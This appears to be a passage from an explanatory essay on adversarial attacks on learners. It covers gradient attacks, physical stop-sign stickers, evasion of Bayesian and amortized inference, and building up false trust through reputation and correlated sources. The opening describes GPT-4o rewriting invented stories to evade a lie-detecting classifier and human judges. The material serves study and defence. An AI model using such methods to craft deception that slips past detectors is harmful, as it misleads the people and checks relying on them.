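One of their lie detectors was a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases. It judged 64% of the original stories correctly. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each invented story, the classifier's estimate that the story was true, and the ten word stems that mattered most to the classifier, such as "ago", "year" and "recent". They asked GPT-4o to rewrite the story to raise that estimate. Accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing, and the classifier caught only 55% of the invented stories, down from 80%.

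Human readers could not tell the original true and invented stories apart when asked directly. They did slightly better when told to rate only how detailed each story was, rating true stories 0.30 standard deviations higher on average. This difference disappeared when GPT-4o rewrote the invented stories to seem more detailed.

The rewrites worked only on the judge they were written for. Those aimed at people left the classifier at 63%, and those aimed at the classifier left the human difference at 0.36. An attacker therefore needs to know what the judge relies on. Neither judge was very good, so the study provides little evidence of whether such rewrites would fool a strong lie detector. But GPT-4o had only one attempt at each story and never saw the classifier's score, so an attacker who could keep trying would probably do better.

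### Following the gradient

A spammer who knows the filter's counts can pick the words with the lowest ratios. Similarly, an attacker who knows an image model can calculate how much its output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These numbers form the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's weights, so the calculation is fast even for a large network.

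A small linear example shows why the gradient is so useful. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each one by a weight of either 0.5 or −0.5, and adds up the results to get the log odds that the picture shows a cat. For one photograph the log odds are 3, so the classifier is 95% sure. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the log odds by only 0.005, but together they give

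change in log odds = 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5

The log odds fall from 3 to −2, so the probability of a cat falls from 95% to 12%. Few people would notice a change of 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file.

Random noise of the same size would typically move the log odds by only about 0.16, because most of its effects would cancel out. With 10,000 pixels, the attacker's change would move them by 50 and random noise by about 0.5. The attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the number of values in the input, which is why a model can cope well with blurred or grainy pictures and still fail against an attacker.

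Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) turned this reasoning into an attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If J is the model's error on the correct answer and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, the attacker uses

altered input = x + ε × sign(gradient of J with respect to x)

A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network that sorts photographs, a change of 0.007 per pixel altered its classification of a photograph.

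Later attacks repeat the calculation. In projected gradient descent, the attacker repeatedly calculates the gradient, takes a small step, and moves the input back within the attack budget if the step took it outside. Researchers call the inputs produced by such attacks adversarial examples.

### Why such small changes work

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these mistakes to linearity. Neural networks can represent very complicated functions, but engineers build them from mostly linear parts because those are easier to train. The researchers argued that near any one picture, a network behaves much like the 1,000-pixel classifier, and many tiny changes add up.

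*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along a straight line from a picture to its altered version, and found that they were less linear in the attack direction than in random directions. Explaining these attacks by the network's linearity is therefore probably too simple. The gradient is evidently a good enough guide for an attack to succeed even if the network is not linear along the whole line.

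Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argued that pictures contain patterns that predict the right answer well. People do not use these patterns, and a small change can destroy them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises their two main results. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary images well. When the researchers removed the fragile patterns from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate.

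The first result is the more surprising. Suppose pictures of dogs are altered so that a network classifies them as cats, and are then labelled "cat". To a person, the labels are wrong. But if a new network trained on these pictures can recognise real cats, the alterations must have contained real information about cats. On this account, fragile patterns are like the words "agenda" and "minutes" in that their likelihood ratios are correct for data nobody has manipulated, but an attacker can add them with almost no effort.

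Recent work looks inside the network instead. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions to store them in, so it stores them in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose the direction for "cat" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features. If an attacker raises each of those features by 0.1, the reading for "cat" rises by

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

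This could be as much as a real cat would add. Ordinary pictures rarely activate so many overlapping features at once, so the network works well unless someone deliberately chooses a combination that does.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial networks. More superposition generally made a network easier to attack, and training a network to resist attack reduced its superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that the reduction may occur because the features a network drops as it becomes more robust interfere more with other features than the ones it keeps do.

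*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that overlap between features can make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. The researchers trained simple networks on an artificial task in which they could always calculate the right answer. When a network had a separate dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and the changes to the inputs closely matched those predicted from the overlaps.

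The same experiments help explain why an attack built on one network often works on another, so an attacker can practise on a substitute. When the input features were unrelated, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

The pattern was weaker in image classifiers. A network that squeezed ten classes into two dimensions showed a correlation of 0.89 between the predicted and actual effects of an attack on the other classes, but it classified only 59% of ordinary pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89% but the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples.

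Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They measured how much of the space of possible images a network classifies as, say, a cat. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network classified the image as a cat with at least 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spanned. For a standard network trained on small colour images, they spanned about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions. Real photographs of one class spanned about 10 by the same measure.

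If the images that a network confidently calls "cat" fill almost the whole space of possible images, then every picture of a dog is close to one of them. Similarly, a random point in a room is always right next to the three-dimensional air, but usually some distance from a two-dimensional sheet of paper hanging there. Across 18 networks of varying robustness, those that were harder to fool had lower-dimensional regions of images that they accepted as a given class. Even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions, and most of the accepted images looked like noise to people.

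These accounts are compatible. The geometric one describes how large a region of inputs a network accepts but doesn't explain why training makes it so large. Fragile patterns and superposition are both possible reasons. None of these accounts gives us reason to expect the problem to go away as a model becomes more accurate on ordinary test data.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Attackers in the physical world cannot set individual pixels, and a camera sees an object from many distances and angles. Eykholt and colleagues showed in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018) that an attack can still work under these conditions. They optimised a pattern over many views of a sign and put it on a real stop sign as black and white stickers. To a person it looked like a vandalised stop sign, but their classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph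 and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car.

The researchers attacked a classifier they had trained themselves, whose weights they knew, rather than a car's driving system. The experiment shows that printed camouflage can fool a recognition model, but not how often it would fool a vehicle that also uses maps, other sensors and a sequence of frames.

### Attacking a Bayesian prediction

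A Bayesian model outputs an estimate of its uncertainty with each prediction. This might help users catch strange inputs, since they can set aside those with high uncertainty for a person to check. But the estimate is also calculated from the input, so an attacker can target it directly.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) show how in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. Their target is the posterior predictive distribution, which is what the model believes about a new outcome. In the drug example, the posterior for the average fall in blood pressure was centred on 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. The prediction for one new patient has the same centre but a standard deviation of about 2.2, because patients also differ from one another. In general, for a new input x and training data D,

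p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, γ) p(γ | D) dγ

where γ stands for all the model's unknown parameters. The model makes a prediction for every plausible setting of the parameters and averages them, giving more weight to the more probable settings. The attacker leaves D alone and replaces x with a nearby input x′.

In one version of the attack, the attacker wants to change a single number, such as the average prediction or the expected profit from a decision. Call that number μ(x′) and the attacker's target G. The attacker minimises

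( μ(x′) − G )²

while keeping x′ within a distance ε of the true input. For linear regression, the answer is a formula. Suppose the estimated coefficients are −1 and 2, and the true input is (1, 1), so the prediction is −1 + 2 = 1. To raise it to 2 with the smallest possible change, the attacker moves the input in the direction of the coefficients, to (0.8, 1.4). The new prediction is −0.8 + 2.8 = 2.

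More complicated models have no such formula, but the attacker can estimate the gradient from samples:

gradient = 2 ( μ(x′) − G ) × (gradient of μ at x′)

The attacker draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates outcomes from them, and averages the results to estimate each factor. The two factors need separate sets of samples, because using the same set for both would make their errors related and the product wrong on average. The attacker then takes a step, moves the input back within the budget if necessary, and draws new samples.

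An attacker can also try to reshape the whole predicted distribution, for instance to make a prediction both higher and less certain. The attacker chooses a target distribution and minimises the KL divergence from it to the model's prediction, the measure Carreau and colleagues used for poisoning. The gradient of this divergence contains one average divided by another, and replacing both with sample averages gives a biased estimate. Arce and colleagues correct the bias by starting with a small sample and adding randomly chosen corrections from larger ones, weighted so that the estimate is right on average.

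Like the poisoning attacks on Bayesian models, both of these need only samples from the posterior, not a formula for it.

### What the attacks achieved

Arce and colleagues first attacked linear regressions on three public datasets. The attacker wanted to double the average prediction, and the table shows how far the predictions remained from that target.

| Dataset | No attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 |
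|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 |
| Heating needs of buildings | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 |
| California house prices | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

The house price model was easy to steer, and the heating model was much harder. The wine result is less alarming than it looks, because doubling the average meant aiming for a quality of about 12 in a dataset whose scores run from 3 to 8, and anyone who looked at the predictions would notice.

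A more realistic test involved a small Bayesian neural network and a winery that reports slightly false chemical measurements to a rating agency. With honest measurements, the winery's expected profit was about 1.4. A change of size 0.5 raised it to the winery's target of 3. The researchers then targeted the whole predicted distribution, seeking a higher and less certain quality score. With changes limited to size 0.7, the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeded 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 90%.

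The researchers also tested whether an attacker could defeat a defense that sets uncertain cases aside. They trained a Bayesian network to read handwritten digits, then showed it both digits and letters. Before the attack, its uncertainty was usually low for digits and high for letters, as it should be. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one digit and largest when it gives each of the ten digits 10%.

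A small change to the pixels made the model uncertain about ordinary digits. Making it confident about letters was harder, but a change of size 0.5 almost removed the difference in entropy between letters and digits. Accuracy then dropped sharply for a user who kept only the pictures with the lowest uncertainty, because the letters were no longer easy to separate from the digits.

Raising uncertainty is not always possible, and a regression shows why. The variance of a prediction has two parts:

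predictive variance = noise in the outcome + uncertainty about the coefficients at x

In this model the attacker cannot change the noise by altering x. With 1,000 training examples and two unrelated inputs, the coefficients are known so precisely that there is almost nothing to attack. With only ten examples, the attacker can move x away from the training data, where the model has less information for its predictions. Even a model with 1,000 examples was vulnerable when its two inputs had a correlation of about 0.98, because the data then contained little information about inputs that break the usual pattern.

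These were white-box attacks, but partial knowledge was often enough. An attacker who did not know the wine network's design did almost as well as one who did. An attacker who knew only the seven most useful of the eleven measurements did better than one who had a third of the training data, and one who knew only the seven least useful did worst. In a simple regression, however, an attacker with different data and a different prior never raised the model's uncertainty as intended. Secrecy can therefore help, but how much depends on the model and the attacker's goal.

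### The claim that Bayesian models resist attack

Several researchers have argued that Bayesian neural networks are inherently hard to fool. An ordinary network has one set of weights, while a Bayesian one averages over many plausible sets, so a change that fools one set may not fool the others. *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods* (2020) reported "excellent robustness" for networks sampled with full MCMC. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) supported the claim with theory and experiments, but acknowledged that the theory is guaranteed only for infinitely large networks and that approximations requiring less computation have no guarantee. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had already pointed out that no one can check the necessary assumptions in practice.

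In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) accepted the theory but re-ran experiments that other researchers had offered as evidence for it. In the published results, a Bayesian network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact method in common use, still classified 97% of handwritten digits correctly under attack. After Feng and colleagues fixed errors in the code, it classified about 2% correctly.

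The errors in the earlier code made the network look safe only because they weakened the attack. A Bayesian network's answer is an average over many sampled networks, so the attacker should follow the gradient of that average's error. The code instead averaged the gradients of the separate networks, and numerical problems turned many of those gradients into zeros, which give an attacker no direction to follow.

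Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks. Their Bayesian network, trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, classified 99.3% of clean digits correctly but only 0.6% of attacked ones. An ordinary network of the same design classified 1.1% of attacked digits correctly, so the Bayesian approach made no useful difference.

Uncertainty did not reliably expose the attacks either. The researchers mixed clean and attacked digits in equal numbers and rejected the most uncertain first. On their scale, a random choice scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 87.5. When the attack also lowered the network's uncertainty, the three approximations that need less computation scored between 17 and 28, because they rejected clean digits before attacked ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60 on digits and 41 on pictures of clothing. It was clearly better than the approximations but still a poor detector,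 and it is too slow for large networks.

The claim of natural resistance to attack therefore fails for networks that people can train. It might still hold for an infinitely large network with an exact posterior, but nobody can build one.

### Density models and learned shortcuts to inference

A user could also try to catch strange inputs with a density model, which learns how probable each input is, and reject any with a low likelihood. This fails because an atypical input can still have a high likelihood.

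Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Apart from a constant,

log p(x) = −½ × (sum of the squared values)

For a typical image, the squared values add up to about 3,072, so the log likelihood is about −1,536. A flat grey image, in which every value is 0, has a log likelihood of 0, the highest possible. The process would still almost never produce one, because there are vastly more typical images, even though each is less probable. A filter that rejects images with low likelihoods would let the grey image through.

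Learned models do the same with real pictures. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues trained density models on photographs of animals and vehicles, but the models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. This was partly because the pixel values in the house-number pictures had a similar average but varied less, which put those pictures nearer to the grey image.

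Bayesian statisticians also use neural networks to save time. MCMC has to start again for every new observation, which can take hours. In amortized inference, a network trains on many simulated cases so that it can compute a posterior directly from an observation. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) uses the term only for methods that need no further training or approximation when new data arrive. The network does this almost instantly, but it can misjudge an observation just as an image classifier can misjudge a picture.

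An exact posterior usually moves only a little when the data move a little. If someone altered each of the five readings in the drug example by at most 0.1, the centre of the posterior would also move by at most 0.1. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023) tested whether learned shortcuts behave as well in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*. They looked for the small change δ to an observation that most altered the network's posterior q:

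maximise KL( q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ) ), with δ no larger than ε

The researchers tried this on six tasks, including models of an epidemic, of predators and prey, and of a nerve cell. In all but one, a simple linear model, the attack shifted the posterior by several orders of magnitude more than random noise of the same size. In one nerve-cell example, the recording showed a single electrical spike. After a barely visible change to the recording, the network inferred parameters that produced two spikes when simulated.

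That check matters because a changed observation should change the posterior somewhat. Parameters from a correct posterior would have reproduced the altered recording, but these reproduced neither the altered recording nor the original. Under stronger attacks the networks also became overconfident, with posteriors concentrated around wrong values. Attacks built for different networks looked different, which suggests that they exploited flaws in each network rather than real ambiguity in the data.

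*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) describes a similar attack on DINGO, a network that infers the properties of colliding black holes from detector data. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until DINGO gave almost the same posterior as for GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected. The crafted data looked different from the real signal.

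A slower check corrected the error. The researchers took the parameter values that DINGO proposed and gave each one a weight:

weight = p(x | θ) p(θ) / q(θ | x)

The numerator uses the physicists' own likelihood and prior, so a value that explains the data badly receives little weight, even if the network gave it a high probability. The reweighted posterior was accurate even for the crafted data. The check works here because physicists can write down the likelihood. Owners of spam filters and image classifiers can't use it, because their only likelihoods are the ones the model has learned.

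## Why a learner that trusts quickly is cheaper to steer

An attacker who cannot poison the data or craft a deceptive input can still give the learner false information and hope it trusts the source. Whether this works depends on how reliable the learner rates the source and how much evidence it required before settling on that rating. A small model shows how both factors affect the effort an attack takes.

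### One source and one claim

An office pays a supplier every month. In any given month there is a 1% chance that the supplier has moved to a new bank account. Call that claim H. A source asserts H whenever H is true. When H is false, it asserts H anyway with probability 1 − r, where r is its reliability. The likelihood ratio of the assertion is therefore

likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − r)

and the office multiplies its prior odds of 1 to 99 by this number.

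| Reliability r | Likelihood ratio | Belief in H after one assertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50% |

The figure is only 9% because H is false far more often than it is true, even though the source lies only one time in ten when H is false. In 10,000 months, H is true in 100 and false in 9,900. The source asserts H in all 100 of the true cases and in 990 of the false ones, so only 100 of its 1,090 assertions are right.

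A fraudster asserts H whether or not it is true, so the correct likelihood ratio is 1 and the office's belief in H should stay at 1%. If the office has assigned the fraudster a reliability of 0.99, one email raises that belief to 50%. Overrating a source does the most harm near the top of the scale. Using 0.99 where 0.9 would be right multiplies the evidence by ten, while using 0.5 where 0.1 would be right less than doubles it.

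### Three sources with one author

Now three sources assert H, each with a reliability of 0.9. The office multiplies 10 by 10 by 10, gets a ratio of 1,000, and ends up 91% sure of H.

This is correct only if the sources are independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines independence as each source reporting on its own item, unaffected by what the other sources report. If one attacker wrote all three messages, the second and third were certain to follow the first and add no evidence, so the ratio should stay at 10 and the belief at 9%. The spam filter made the same error when it counted "prize" and "winner" as separate evidence.

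A little suspicion corrects much of the error. Let c be the probability that all the messages have one author. If H is false, the chance of seeing three assertions is

0.1 × c + 0.001 × (1 − c)

With c at 10%, this is 0.0109, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 92 and belief falls from 91% to 48%. More messages hardly help the attacker after that, because the ratio cannot exceed 10/c, or 100, which limits belief to about 50%.

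Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, work out how far a sender can exploit a receiver who never has this suspicion. In one example, a question has two equally likely answers, and the sender wants the receiver to be at least two-thirds sure of the wrong one. The receiver knows how accurate each signal is on its own but assumes they are independent. With one signal, the sender succeeds a third of the time. Sending copies of one signal succeeds at most half the time. Signals that partly disagree work better, and with ten of them the sender succeeds two-thirds of the time.

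In the ten-signal design, each signal is right 60% of the time. All ten are right in a third of cases, and only four are right in the rest. In those cases, the receiver sees six signals for the wrong answer and four for the right one, calculates odds of (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25 to 1, and is 69% sure of the wrong answer. Checking each source's record would not reveal the trick, because each source really is right 60% of the time. A receiver who understood the pattern across the sources would know the right answer every time.

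As the number of signals grows, the sender's success rate approaches 100%. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the sender designs every signal and the receiver does not suspect any connection between them.

### What a good record costs

A learner rarely knows a source's reliability in advance and has to estimate it from the source's record. A common way to do this is with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which works like a memory of a honest reports and b lies. The estimated reliability is a/(a + b). After n more honest reports it becomes

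estimated reliability = (a + n) / (a + b + n)

A quick learner starts from Beta(1,1), as if it had already seen one honest report and one lie, so it first estimates the chance that a report is honest at 0.5. A slow learner starts from Beta(1,9), so its first estimate is 0.1.

| Estimated reliability | Honest reports needed by the quick learner | Honest reports needed by the slow learner |
|---|---|---|
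| 0.9 | 8 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 890 |

Substituting the estimate into 1/(1 − r) gives a likelihood ratio of (a + b + n)/b. Each honest report therefore adds 1/b to the ratio, which is 1 for the quick learner and 1/9 for the slow one.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust someone with unknown motives. Reliable behaviour builds credibility, and in some situations that person can gain by using it to deceive the agent. Suppose each honest report costs an attacker $10 to produce and the final lie would earn $500. Getting the learner to estimate the attacker's reliability at 0.9 costs $80 with the quick learner and $800 with the slow one, so only the quick learner is worth attacking.

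The caution that protects the slow learner also makes it underuse every honest source until that source has built up a long record. After eight honest reports, its estimate is only 0.5. If the source then asserts something that both learners considered 50% likely, the quick learner becomes 91% sure and the slow one 67%.

Both calculations count a report only if the learner has checked it and the source would have gained by lying. An attacker would rather build a record from truths it loses nothing by telling, such as yesterday's share prices. If the learner counts those too, the attacker can earn its trust while giving up very little, whatever prior the learner started from.

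### Slow to trust, slow to stop trusting

Requiring ten times as many honest reports also protects the slow learner less than it seems to if the attacker plans to lie more than once. Suppose the learner detects every lie and adds 1 to b each time. The quick learner's estimate drops from 0.90 to 0.82 after one lie and to 0.75 after two. The slow learner has already received 80 honest reports, so one lie lowers its estimate only to 0.89.

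If the attacker stops once the estimate is below 0.8, it can tell the quick learner 2 lies for 8 honest reports, and the slow learner 12 lies for 80. Each lie therefore takes 4 honest reports with the quick learner and about 7 with the slow one. The slow learner can restore the tenfold difference by counting each exposed lie as ten. Two lies then bring its estimate below 0.8, so the attacker needs 40 honest reports for each lie.

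Punishing lies works only if the liar has to keep the same name. On many websites, anyone can drop a bad reputation by registering again. Feldman and Chuang call this whitewashing in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*. A liar can therefore always get at least as much trust as a newcomer.

If new accounts are free, an attacker can also skip the honest reports. Say ten accounts with no record all assert H, and both learners start with a 1% belief in H and treat the accounts as independent. The quick learner gives each report a likelihood ratio of 2, for a combined ratio of 1,024, and its belief rises to 91%. The slow learner gives each a ratio of 10/9, and its belief rises to only about 3%.

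Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what a community can do about this. In their model, players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate, and anyone can take a new name for free. A good deal of cooperation survives if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players for a while. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium in a large community allows substantially more cooperation. Free name changes therefore harm honest newcomers, who are distrusted along with the dishonest ones.

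### Trust without a check

Often the learner never finds out whether a report was true. It may then judge the source by how well the report fits what it already believes. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) sets out an influential model of this kind by the philosopher Eric Olsson. Let P be the learner's belief in a claim and t its average estimate of the source's reliability. After the source asserts the claim,

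new belief = tP / ( tP + (1 − t)(1 − P) )

The learner also reweights each possible reliability x in proportion to xP + (1 − x)(1 − P), so a source gains trust by asserting things that the learner already finds probable. (Olsson's source can also be wrong when the claim is true, so a reliability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9 here and not 10.)

An attacker can exploit the link between the two updates. Suppose a learner starts with a 50% belief in a claim and a Beta(2,1) distribution for the source's reliability, which has a mean of 0.67, and the source then asserts the claim three times.

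| Assertions | Belief in the claim | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.75 |

The first assertion raised the claim's probability, and the learner, without checking anything, then treated that higher probability as evidence that the source was reliable. If the source was only repeating itself, the learner's belief in the claim should have stayed at 67%.

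The same kind of reasoning can protect a learner when a claim is surprising. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe someone who gives a probability τ to the source working as stated and 1 − τ to some alternative. The likelihood of a signal s is then a mixture:

likelihood = τ × (likelihood as stated) + (1 − τ) × (likelihood under the alternative)

One example is an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money. Suppose a real acquaintance would send it 1% of the time when in need and 0.1% of the time otherwise, while a scammer who had taken over the account would send it half the time in either case. The reader starts out 99% sure that the account is genuine. Averaged over both possible senders, the probability of the email is 1.49% if the acquaintance is in need and 0.599% if not, a ratio of 2.5 instead of the 10 for a genuine account. If 1% of acquaintances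 are in need, the email raises the reader's belief that this one is in need to 2.5%, compared with 9% if the reader trusted the account completely. The reader's trust in the account falls from 99% to 18%.

A reader with complete trust would consider only the ratio of 10 and ignore how rare such emails are. Noor and Yang show that ignoring rarity distinguishes complete trust from partial trust. They also cite an experiment in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they did not completely trust their source of information. However, Noor and Yang show that partial trust produces a form of confirmation bias, since a learner that doubts surprising messages will also doubt an honest source with surprising news.

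### How far one observation can move an estimate

Measurements raise the same problem as assertions. In the drug example, the readings were 8, 3, 1, 0 and −2, and a bell-curve (Gaussian) likelihood centred the posterior on their average, 2. With that likelihood, someone who alters a single record can move the centre any distance. Changing the 8 to 108 moves it to 22, and changing the 8 to 1,008 moves it to 202.

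In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) traces this to the logarithm in Bayes' rule. An observation's negative log-likelihood grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so the model will fit every other record badly if that avoids giving one record a probability near zero. Collecting more data does not generally solve the problem.

One remedy limits how hard each observation can pull on the estimate. The Huber loss, introduced in 1964, penalises small errors by their square, as a Gaussian model does, but large errors only in proportion to their size. If the switch from squared to linear comes at an error of 2 points, a reading 1,000 points above the estimate pulls no harder than one 2 points above it.

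| Value recorded for the first patient | Gaussian estimate | Huber estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 108 | 22 | 1.33 |
| 1,008 | 202 | 1.33 |

An attacker who controls two of the five records does little better, since replacing both the 8 and the 3 with enormous numbers moves the Huber estimate only to 1.5. An attacker who controls three has a majority and can put the estimate anywhere. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) proves more generally that a posterior of this type has bounded influence only if each observation's pull is bounded, and that with an uninformative prior and a loss like Huber's, an attacker needs half of the data to move it arbitrarily far.

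A heavy-tailed likelihood, such as Student's t, similarly limits the influence of outliers by treating extreme readings as rare but possible. Jewson notes that statisticians have found regressions in which even the tails of Student's t were too light to ignore outliers.

Tempering uses the weighted posterior from the deletion attacks but gives every observation the same weight w, usually below 1. With w = 0.5, the 95% interval for the drug widens from (0.25, 3.75) to (−0.48, 4.48), but its centre is still 2, and changing the 8 to 108 still moves the centre to 22. Marusic and colleagues find the same in large samples, where a single weight affects only the spread of the posterior, while separate weights for each observation also affect its centre. Tempering therefore makes a learner less confident and more reliant on its prior, but it does not limit how far one false record can move the estimate.

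Bounded influence also has drawbacks. The Huber estimate gives less weight to the patient whose pressure fell by 8, who may have responded well. If every reading is genuine and the readings follow a bell curve, this version of the estimate needs about 11% more patients for the same precision.

The Huber estimate also gives little protection against an attacker who uses ordinary values. Deleting the 8 and copying the −2 moves the Gaussian estimate from 2 to 0 and the Huber estimate almost as far, from 1.33 to −0.25.

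Some methods ignore extreme observations entirely. Marusic and colleagues show that no amount of corrupted data can push the resulting posterior arbitrarily far, and they regard this as a defect. If an attacker who controls all of the data cannot move a learner far, clean data will not move it far either.

### The spam filter with a cap

A spam filter can limit influence by capping each word's likelihood ratio. Graham's limits on each word's spam probability keep its ratio between 1/99 and 99. A much tighter cap would keep it between 1/4 and 4. These are the results for the message from the evasion example, to which the spammer adds "agenda" and "minutes":

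| Words in the message | Probability of spam, no cap | Probability of spam, capped |
|---|---|---|
| prize | 95% | 80% |
| prize, agenda | 57% | 50% |
| prize, agenda, minutes | 8% | 20% |

With the cap, the message with two added words looks more suspicious than it did without one, but it still gets through because the cap also weakens the evidence from "prize". If the owner blocks only messages scored above 90%, the original spam would now get through even without added words.

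The tighter cap helps more when the spammer knows one word that strongly indicates legitimate mail, as "Lisp" did for Graham. A spam message with three suspicious words, each with a ratio of 4, has combined odds of 64 to 1 of being spam. Under Graham's limits, adding one word with a ratio of 1/99 lowers the odds to 0.65 to 1, a 39% probability of spam, and the message gets through. With the tighter cap, the same word lowers the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, and the spammer would need three such words to reach even odds.

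*Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) proves a comparable guarantee for choosing between two statistical models. The usual comparison uses log-likelihoods, which put no limit on how much one observation can contribute. A score based on the β-divergence limits each observation's contribution to a constant C. If a share ε of the data is false, the average difference between the models' scores changes by at most 2εC. With C = 1 and 5% false data, a model that leads by more than 0.1 on clean data will stay ahead.

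In both cases the protection depends on the attacker's resources. The cap limits the effect of each word but not the number of words. Every good word the spammer adds can divide the odds by another 4, and typing fifty takes almost no effort.

### Gain and precision

Engineers and neuroscientists describe quick and slow trust with a single number, the gain. A learner that tracks a changing quantity can update its estimate with the rule

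new estimate = old estimate + gain × (observation − old estimate)

In the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, the gain is the weight the learner gives to new data. It is high when the learner is unsure of its own estimate and considers the source precise. *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to explain people's trust in robots. It describes precision as the estimated reliability of prediction errors, the gaps between what a person expects and what happens, and compares it to the Kalman gain. Too much trust in a machine can cause accidents, while too little leaves the machine underused.

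If the estimate is 2 and an attacker keeps reporting 12, a learner with a gain of 0.5 reaches 7 after one report, while a learner with a gain of 0.1 takes seven. But the attacker can move the slower learner from 2 to 7 at once by reporting 52. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) proves that observations have unbounded influence under the standard linear-Gaussian update, and that giving suitably less weight to observations far from the prediction bounds their influence. A low gain therefore makes an attack harder only if the learner also limits the effect of extreme reports.

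In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, Shah and Pashea (2026) simulated an agent that keeps a separate confidence level for each of four partners. Confidence affects how firmly the agent acts on its beliefs about a partner but does not change the beliefs. In each round, the agent can invest up to 5 units with a partner. For each unit invested, it gains half a unit if the partner cooperates and loses the unit if not.

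In the betrayal test, one partner, an exploiter, cooperated about 70% of the time until round 31, when the researchers turned it hostile and cut the rate to 10%. Investing all 5 units earns an average of 0.25 units per round at the earlier rate and loses an average of 4.25 at the later one, so trusting the partner fully for one round after the switch wipes out the average gain from 17 rounds before it. Shah and Pashea found that confidence built up before the switch could still affect the agent's choices afterwards.

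They also varied how strongly confidence responded to new evidence. A stronger response made confidence swing more widely but did not steadily raise earnings. In the betrayal test, an agent that started out trusting and reacted strongly to evidence earned the most on average, though no setting was best on every measure. That result favours quick trust when the learner sees every response and can withdraw its trust just as quickly. However, the partners followed a script and did not try to exploit the agent's particular settings.

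### When the attacker knows the rule

Real attackers study the rule. In *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems*, Ge and Zhu (2024) criticise computer security models that treat trust as a fixed or random quantity to estimate. They argue that trust is a strategic interaction, which an attacker can shape.

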